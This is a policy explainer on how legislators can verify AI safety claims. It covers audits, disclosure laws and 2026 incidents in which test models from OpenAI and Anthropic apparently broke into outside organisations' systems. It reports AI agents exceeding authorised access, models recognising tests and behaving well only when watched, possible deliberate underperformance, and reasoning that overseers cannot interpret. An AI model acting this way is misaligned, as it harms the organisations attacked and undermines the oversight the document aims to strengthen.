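GAO could in principle audit the testing for legislators, since it has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but agencies can resist. GAO spent 18 months examining the data security of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, and reported in September 2026 that it could not determine how much access DOGE's teams had to agencies' systems. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* describes how two agencies did not respond to GAO's requests for that information and others answered only in part.

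In one of the refusals, the general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) argued that GAO had no authority to carry out an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member. GAO rejected this argument. The refusal is directly relevant to AI because NOAA and the center that tests AI models are both part of the Department of Commerce, so a ranking member who asked GAO to review the center's tests might meet the same objection. Hassan's request as a ranking member succeeded because the covert tests didn't require anyone's records. Once she is a chair, that particular objection will not apply to her.

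A committee can oversee this testing without knowing every secret. It could ask the center when it received each model and in which version, what dangers it tested for, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The center could present the sensitive findings in a closed briefing.

### Models that suspect a test

An honest tester with good access can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are being tested. *Loss of Oversight*, a paper from that May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the institute, covers the wider problem. It draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after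 an incident.

Suppose an outside test of a model's behaviour normally passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, but an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and then behaves perfectly. It will pass whenever it recognises the test and 20% of the time otherwise, which is 60% overall. An aide who was 70% confident that the model was safe should then be only about 78% confident after a pass. The figure was the same for the tester who wanted to be hired again, although this tester is completely honest.

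Adding testers may not help much if the model can recognise all their tests, because they may all pass a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. This recognition matters less when testers are measuring what a model can do with its safeguards removed, though a model could also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose.

Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, and they can also examine what models did in ordinary work. In its recommendations on loss of control, METR proposes that outside evaluators analyse incidents inside the companies and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. Studying real incidents avoids much of the artificiality of tests, but evaluators need the developer's logs and will have difficulty finding incidents that the developer's monitors missed.

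## What could Congress verify about the 2026 security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic?

In the spring and summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Members of Congress questioned both companies about the incidents for the next two months. The members learned roughly how large the biggest incident, the breach of Hugging Face, was, mainly because OpenAI had let three outside researchers read some of its logs. They could not learn which OpenAI managers had known about the early warnings, or whether the safeguards on either company's public products would have prevented the incidents.

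### From the first disclosures to the hearing

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems and that it suspected an AI agent. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility five days later in a notice it later updated several times. By 29 July, OpenAI was working with the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of what the models had done.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. The search covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations.

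The next day the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for much more. Casar's letter to OpenAI (2026) contained 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, and 28 colleagues signed it. Casar's letter to Anthropic (2026) contained 17 questions, and 21 colleagues signed it. In both letters the signatories asked the companies to publish the logs of the incidents and to answer by 24 August. They were all Democrats, the minority party in the House, so they could not compel a reply.

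Anthropic answered Casar on the day of the deadline. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood Research published theirs, and replied to him on 31 August, a week late. Casar wrote back to both companies on 2 September. He called each reply "insufficient", complained that neither company had released its logs, and asked for full answers by 15 September.

Two senators wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, asked seven questions, including whether OpenAI had limited the outside investigation. Josh Hawley, who had earlier demanded documents about chatbots, opened an investigation as chairman of a homeland security subcommittee. According to MeriTalk (2026), his letter asked OpenAI to provide source code, internal communications, logs and its agreements with outside auditors by 1 October. Because Hawley was a chairman from the majority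 party, OpenAI had more reason to worry about ignoring him than about ignoring Casar, but his letter was still a request and not a subpoena.

Hawley invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived five days before the hearing (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

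### The terms of the outside investigation

Lawmakers took many of their facts about the Hugging Face breach from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, rather than the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how the company had compiled the data and pointed out that some was missing.

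OpenAI limited the researchers' investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI conducted its investigation, or whether its planned fixes would work.

METR took no fee, as usual, but it used about $400,000 in free credits. It could not keep the credits or spend them elsewhere, so they were less of an inducement than a fee of the same size. The figure is also a rough estimate of what Congress would have to pay for a second team to repeat the work without OpenAI's help.

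The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days would have had at most ten minutes for each one. They therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". METR's broad findings could still be right even if the agents made many mistakes, but a precise percentage might not be. A committee with access to the transcripts could have people read a random sample and count how often the agents had misclassified something.

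OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

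METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. The admission is a reason to rely more on METR's counts and descriptions than on its praise for OpenAI, since a writer who wants to stay on good terms with a company can more easily soften the tone than change a number.

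Readers might also mistake two reports published on the same day for independent confirmation of each other. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, and OpenAI drew partly on METR's work in writing it. If METR made a mistake, OpenAI may have repeated it.

### Six claims from the letters

The table traces six of the lawmakers' claims to their sources. Some rest on the companies' own admissions, which are usually good evidence, but others go beyond their source documents.

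| Claim | What it rests on | Does the evidence support it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic took about three months to notice its first incident (Casar, September) | Anthropic's reply of 24 August | Yes, and Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the delay | Network logs could show whether anyone saw a warning earlier |
| OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue (Hawley) | The reports of 26 August | Partly. OpenAI described early warnings, but METR did not examine when the company knew | The alerts, the names of those who read them, and the decision to continue |
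| OpenAI gave the outside researchers data on only a single week (Blumenthal) | A New York Times article | Nearly. The agreed period was 18 days, but almost all the transcripts came from the last seven | The agreement with METR, and a list of what METR requested and received |
| OpenAI redacted "many important details" about the main model (Hawley) | The published reports | Partly. METR reports no unmarked redactions that mattered to its own conclusions | An unredacted copy in confidence, or a list of redactions with reasons |
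| Nobody outside Anthropic can evaluate its assurance about its production safeguards (Casar, September) | Anthropic's reply, and its refusal to release the logs | Yes, for these three incidents | An outside team replaying the logged actions against the safeguards |
| Anthropic blamed faulty test arrangements because of what its models wrote about their own beliefs (Casar, August) | Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July | Probably. Anthropic ran further experiments but gave Casar few results | New runs with stronger signs that the targets were real |

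**What OpenAI knew** is the most serious question in the letters. According to Casar's second letter to OpenAI (2026), the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the evaluations continued both times. In his second letter to Anthropic, Casar adds that one OpenAI team noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate it. These facts show that OpenAI had warnings, but not that anyone with the authority to stop the tests understood them and carried on regardless, which is closer to what Hawley meant by "reckless". An unread alert would point to bad monitoring, which is much less serious than a manager reading an alert and dismissing it. A committee would also want to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

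Casar dates the agents' first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary to 26 May, about seven weeks before the end of the period that METR studied. Whether the researchers received one week of data or two and a half is disputed, but either way they missed most of those seven weeks.

The redactions are harder to judge because Hawley and METR may both be right. METR's statement excludes the redactions it marked in the text and covers only information that was important to METR's conclusions about how the agents behaved. Hawley also wanted to know who was responsible, so details of how OpenAI had built the main model could have mattered a great deal to him even if they would not have changed METR's account of the attack.

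News reports differ on which document Hawley's complaint was about. MeriTalk presents it as part of his criticism of the outside assessment, but Axios' *Scoop*, the first article about the letter, connects it to OpenAI's own report. METR's statement applies only to METR's report, so an aide would need to find out which document Hawley meant before using that statement to rebut the complaint.

Hawley also objected that the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. This is a good objection because a transcript only records what a model did once. Researchers who can query the model can change the instructions, run the task again and find out which instruction made the difference. METR has since asked for such access in investigations of serious incidents, along with the ability to analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face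 incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Would the public products have been safer?

Both companies had been testing models with weaker safeguards than their customers get, so both could argue that the incidents revealed little about the products on sale. Anthropic told Casar that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar replied in his second letter to Anthropic (2026) that no outsider could evaluate this claim without the logs.

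Casar was right. An outsider can attack a public Claude model and see what the safeguards block, but can't tell whether the attempt resembles what happened in April. The claim also requires that the safeguards would have stopped all three incidents. If they stop 90% of such attempts (an illustrative figure) and the incidents were independent, the chance of that is only about 73%.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote more modestly that the safeguards "would add a layer of defense" if newer models behaved in this way. The two statements are compatible, since an effective safeguard is also a layer of defense, but a legislator should not treat them as equivalent, because a layer of defense can fail.

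OpenAI's wording also varied. In a section heading of its technical report (2026), OpenAI wrote that its production guardrails "would have detected" the breach as unsafe, but by 1 September it was claiming that its public safeguards would have prevented it. Detection prevents harm only if a person or program then stops the model in time. OpenAI's security systems had detected suspicious activity twice before the attack, but the tests continued. A committee could ask what happens automatically after a production guardrail raises an alarm, and how long it takes.

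### Did the models believe it was real?

The best question in the August letters concerned Anthropic's explanation of why its models had attacked real organisations. Anthropic attributed the incidents to the software and procedures around the tests rather than to the models' alignment, because the models had wrongly believed the internet was simulated. Casar and his colleagues noted that the published evidence for this belief appeared to be the models' own written reasoning. They cited Anthropic's research finding that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested its explanation in any other way.

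Nobody needed an engineering degree to see why this mattered, but someone involved in the drafting had to know that the research existed. Anthropic's reply described follow-up experiments but, as Casar complained, gave very little information about the results. The company did disclose that Mythos 5 had recognised that its plan would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

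In a later assessment, Anthropic answered part of the question by putting two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what Anthropic calls "concerning rates". They did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which fits Anthropic's explanation. But the environment really was simulated, so the models' statements were correct, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

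A stronger test would vary the evidence that the targets are real. If a model took harmful actions in 30% of runs when there was little such evidence and in 2% when there was a lot, its belief about the environment would explain most of its behaviour. If the second figure were 28%, the belief would look more like an excuse. (These figures are invented.) Testers cannot make the targets fully real without putting someone at risk, so even a well-designed experiment would leave some doubt.

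### What outsiders made it possible to ask

On 10 August the House members had to ask OpenAI for basic facts, such as when the test began and which models were involved. A month later the senators could ask much narrower questions. Their letters raised several subjects that METR had said it did not investigate. Hawley asked about a second wave of attacks on OpenAI's internal systems and about why the auditors' access was limited. Blumenthal asked whether METR and Redwood had received the prompt logs for the whole period, and whether OpenAI had refused them anything.

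Lawmakers also used one company's admissions to question the other. After OpenAI reported that its staff had noticed odd behaviour in May, Casar pressed Anthropic on whether anyone there, or at its testing partner Irregular, had seen unexpected network traffic before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. He had asked something similar in August, but he could now point to OpenAI, where employees had noticed the odd behaviour and not passed it on.

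Some outsiders could gather evidence without OpenAI's permission. Blumenthal cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. An agent's description of itself is weak evidence of who was running it, and OpenAI's network records would be much stronger. But the posts gave Blumenthal a specific event to ask about, one that OpenAI had not included in the scope of METR's work. The UK's AI Security Institute had also reported in early August that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people or services during its tests.

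The Senate hearing added less because no current employee of OpenAI or Anthropic testified. The witnesses were METR president Chris Painter, the head of Apollo Research, a law professor, a cybersecurity executive and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Painter could describe under oath what METR had found, but METR had not studied when OpenAI's managers learned of the problem, so no witness could answer the main charge in Hawley's letter.

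Even the witnesses' figures needed checking. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, but METR's August report gives "tens of thousands". The two figures may count different things, or one may be a mistake. Congress could probably find out by sending METR a written follow-up question.

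Much of the hearing was about legal liability and competition with China, but Senator Andy Kim warned that policymakers don't know how many such incidents occur because companies may never report many of them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked for more public information about incidents and how well safeguards work, and that several senators supported the request. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

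One exchange suggested that logs may become less useful. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that humans could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model produce reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. A committee with such a model's logs could still establish which systems the model entered, but might not be able to tell why. Blumenthal had asked OpenAI what it had done to find out whether technical changes in GPT-6 Astra would cause this difficulty.

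### Questions the companies left open

In his September letters, Casar listed the questions he considered unanswered, several of which the companies could have answered easily. For example, he had asked how and on what date OpenAI classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who made the decision, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation. OpenAI could have answered in a few sentences without revealing anything useful to an attacker, and the answer would have shown whether it had followed its own policy.

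He had asked both companies how often in the past year a model in internal use had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events they had disclosed to anyone. Neither company gave a number. Without one, Congress cannot tell whether such failures are rare or whether the summer's incidents were just the few that became public. A count would still omit any events the companies' monitoring missed, and Anthropic's monitoring had missed an intrusion for three months.

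Casar complained that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied a Reuters report that monitoring systems were disconnected during the company's earlier tests. A denial would at least have given investigators a statement to compare with the records.

Anthropic's figure of three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, also needed context. The rate applies only to the runs Anthropic reviewed, not to its employees' everyday use of the models. Casar was still asking which models, dates and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

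Lawmakers were right to ask whether the lists were complete, because the August reports turned out not to be a full account. In late September, after a further review, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

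Some of the requests were too ambitious. The letters asked for a guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no honest company could give. Publishing every log could also have exposed private data and unrepaired security flaws. A request to give committee staff and their technical advisers the same access as METR would have been harder to refuse, because OpenAI had already shown three outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

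### The companies' defence and the critics

OpenAI told the senators that it had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). It also told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Those members may have learned a good deal, but the public cannot know what OpenAI told them, and one member cannot easily check whether another heard the same answer.

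OpenAI's better defence is what it did for METR. It tripled the researchers' time on site, gave them fuller data when they objected to the gaps, and made staff available during a busy period. According to Casar's September letter to Anthropic, OpenAI had also quarantined the internal model at the centre of the breach and delayed its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards. That delay is stronger evidence that OpenAI took the breach seriously than its statements are.

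Anthropic's reply to Casar skipped some questions, and the company's other actions do not answer them. But Anthropic could point out that it looked for incidents, published what it found and urged other developers to do the same. It met Casar's first deadline, and its reply included facts that a company mainly concerned with its image would have preferred to leave out. By the end of August, it had also committed to an independent review by METR.

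Critics thought Congress's requests were too weak. Mother Jones, a left-leaning magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, called the Senate inquiry "a mild concession" to opposition to the industry and said OpenAI was unlikely to comply. The same article reported that OpenAI gave House members some of the logs on 31 August. Casar wrote that OpenAI had failed to release the logs, and his letter is the better source because he received the reply.

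In Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, welcomed Hawley's investigation but called it "only a start". In another Common Dreams article, two experts, identified as Arnold and Llerena, argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. The second claim slightly overstates OpenAI's control, because Hugging Face could study the attack on its own systems and published a technical report. But it fairly describes the evidence inside OpenAI, where the answers to Hawley's main questions would be.

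Because of the letters, members of Congress now have Anthropic's assurance about its production safeguards in writing. Investigators who later obtain the logs can compare them with that assurance.

### After 1 October

Neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have announced whether OpenAI answered by his deadline. OpenAI may have sent documents privately, in which case Hawley's staff could know much more than the public does. By then Hawley was also promoting a bill, which he had outlined the day before the hearing, to make developers liable for agents they design recklessly.

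Other authorities had started using compulsory powers. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, two days before the company published its report (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued another around the time of Hawley's deadline, and OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and that 15 states led by Iowa were seeking information about the Hugging Face breach.

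A private lawsuit may also produce evidence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California the day before the Senate hearing, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer-access law. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". If the case proceeds, the group can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce internal records, including some that Casar requested in August.

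Attorneys general and regulators often keep evidence confidential while a case is open, so Congress may not see the findings of these investigations for some time. A committee that wants the alerts of 27 June and 5 July sooner would have to subpoena them itself.

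## What rules would make safety documents easier to judge?

Legislators can specify by law what a safety report must contain, who may read the parts withheld from the public, and the penalty for a false statement. California passed the first American law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It is commonly known as SB 53.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, the year before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at his request, then recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that developers, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. Its writers know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. One has since joined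 the California office that receives developers' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

### Contents, format and timing

SB 53's main duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including their danger thresholds, their use of outside assessors and the risks of using their own models internally. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

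Developers would find it harder to disclose selectively if the law specified what a safety document must contain. In the earlier example, a developer reported success for 80% of the safeguards that did not work, so its favourable report raised an aide's confidence from 70% to only 73.5%. If a law specified the tests and banned developers from leaving out failures, that 80% might fall to 40% (again an invented figure). The same favourable report would raise the aide's confidence to about 85%.

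Under SB 53, developers still choose the tests, and they do not have to state how many times they ran each one or on which version of the model. A legislature could require them to file a list of planned tests with a public body and account for each one afterwards. The US has had a similar rule for many clinical trials since 2007. AI developers run far too many informal experiments to register them all, so the rule would have to cover only the tests they use to justify releasing a model.

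A common format would save an aide time when comparing companies, but a format written into a statute would soon be out of date, so someone has to be able to revise it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the bill let California's attorney general update some of its definitions by regulation. In the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will give the state's regulator some power to write rules.

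SB 53 also requires a developer to publish the report before it deploys the model or at the same time. Deploying a model means making it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could hardly have relied on that exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental but gave to all its free users. But a developer can still publish the report on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object first.

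Small firms avoid most of the burden. A developer below the revenue threshold that trains a big enough model must provide only basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and reports of serious incidents. It is also barred from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a small company with a dangerous model could break the law without being fined.

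### What a false statement costs

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, which protects honest mistakes but gives a developer a defence whenever the evidence is uncertain.

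The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company it applies to. If a false statement is worth $100 million to a developer and has a 10% chance of exposure, the expected fine is $100,000. New York cut its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, and a 10% chance of paying that much would make the expected fine $60 million. The company would also suffer damage to its reputation.

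Very large fines may push lawyers to remove detail and soften admissions of problems, which are the most informative part of a safety report. A good-faith exemption reduces that pressure, and so would reserving the largest fines for deliberate deception.

### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model reached that threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

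OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

No public ruling appears to have settled the dispute. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so the Midas Project could not take the case to court itself. But the group could make its accusation by comparing two public documents, without logs or inside sources. Under SB 53, a mismatch between those documents could be illegal.

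The case also shows a weakness in holding companies to promises they write themselves. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. SB 53 makes them publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, but a company can call a change a clarification. Legislators could borrow from contract law, where courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Developers might respond by promising less, so this rule would work best if the law also set minimum contents for frameworks.

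### The evidence behind the documents

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's rule is the same. But neither law gives a public body an explicit right to see that text on request, so an attorney general would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get it.

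Neither law requires developers to keep the logs of their tests. A developer could publish a system card, store the unredacted version for five years, and delete the transcripts that would show whether the card was accurate. A better rule would require developers to keep the records behind each published result for a fixed period and give them to a named public body on request. Keeping test logs raises fewer privacy problems than keeping logs of ordinary use, because tests seldom involve customers' conversations.

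A public body could protect trade secrets by keeping its copies confidential, but someone might hack it or bribe its staff. Officials could instead read the most dangerous material on the developer's premises.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, document their work and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, generally without redactions, to publish summaries where needed, and to keep its documentation for at least ten years. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still obey the act. The Commission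 can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse to cooperate.

### Which incidents count?

According to the state, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

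SB 53 recognises four types of critical incident. Two require a death or injury, caused either by a loss of control or by someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone can easily fall outside all four.

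New York uses the same definitions as California but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline does not help if an incident falls outside those definitions. The European code covers a broader list of incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, and sets deadlines of two to 15 days. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

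If companies had to report every small failure, officials could miss the serious reports among thousands of trivial ones. A law could require a full report of each serious incident and only a quarterly count of the rest. That count would show how often the companies' models had exceeded their authorised limits, which Representative Casar asked both companies without getting an answer.

Newsom has since ordered state agencies to suggest ways to widen the definition (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also asked how to require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of their frameworks. The state published its recommendations, which are not yet law, on 18 November. They include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With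 Framework* (2026).

### Employees who know what is missing

SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

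The list of people an employee may tell is also short. It includes the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not state legislators. The general law does protect employees who testify to a public body about a suspected breach of the law, so the gap mainly concerns dangers that break no law. Outside evaluators are not on the list either, so SB 53's own protection would not have covered Tomek Korbak's messages to METR, which were at the centre of his dispute with OpenAI.

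Companies reasonably want to keep the list short, because an employee who may tell anyone could give trade secrets to a competitor. Adding named legislative staff with a duty of confidentiality would hardly increase that risk. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

### Auditors the developer does not choose

In 2026, Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that auditors must get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The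 developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

These terms rule out the crudest bribery, but the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. A state could instead assign auditors at random and pay them centrally, as in the Gujarat experiment. It would keep a list of approved auditors and fund their pay with a levy on developers. New York is already set to charge large developers for the cost of running its new AI office.

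Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework can pass. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions. The complaint has some force when a framework contains words like "sufficient", but much less when an auditor checks whether a test took place on the stated date or whether the published percentage matches the logs.

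The word "audited" could also mislead legislators. The best protection is to make auditors publish what they examined and what they asked for but did not get. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body in Illinois has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report.

The White House is relying on companies to arrange audits voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that describes four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the accord does not name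 the auditors or set standards for what they must test.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has set the standards. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, with no promise to publish them or send them to Congress. In January, a committee could ask each company for the auditor's name, fee, contract and scope, none of which is likely to be a trade secret.

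### What reaches the legislature

A rule can produce a lot of new information that legislators never see. The table shows what legislators receive under two state laws, the European rules, the accord and a Senate bill.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What developers provide | Who gets the confidential part | What the legislature gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A framework, a report with each model, and critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services | Yearly totals from 2027, and individual incident reports if officials decide to send them |
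| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from 2028 to party leaders and the senior members of two committees |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Risk assessments, model reports and serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Public summaries, and the Commission's reviews of the act |
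| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls and an outside audit | Each company's board | Nothing by right |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025, not passed | Models, code and data for federal testing | The Department of Energy | Recommendations for permanent oversight |

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about models the public has never seen. But the clause that lets officials pass reports to the Legislature mentions only incidents and employees' complaints, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries of internal risk with other government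 bodies.

The yearly reports in both states will combine incidents and remove names. A legislator may learn that there were four incidents but not that one company had all of them. If so few incidents qualify that the totals would identify a company, officials may feel they have to leave out more.

Secrecy is easier to justify when the legislature has nobody qualified to read the material. California's officials must consider trade secrets and security before sending the Legislature a report, and they will worry less about sharing details with two technical specialists in a secure room than with a whole committee. Congress already has staff with security clearances who read intelligence files for its members. It could have similar staff read AI safety documents, whether or not it revives the Office of Technology Assessment.

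Under an executive order on AI oversight that Trump signed in June 2026, the administration developed a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him to publish the framework, which need not reveal the details of particular tests.

### Promises, disclosure, audits or liability?

Most participants in this debate accept that developers should publish something about safety. They disagree about whether publication should be mandatory, who should check what is published, and who should pay when things go wrong.

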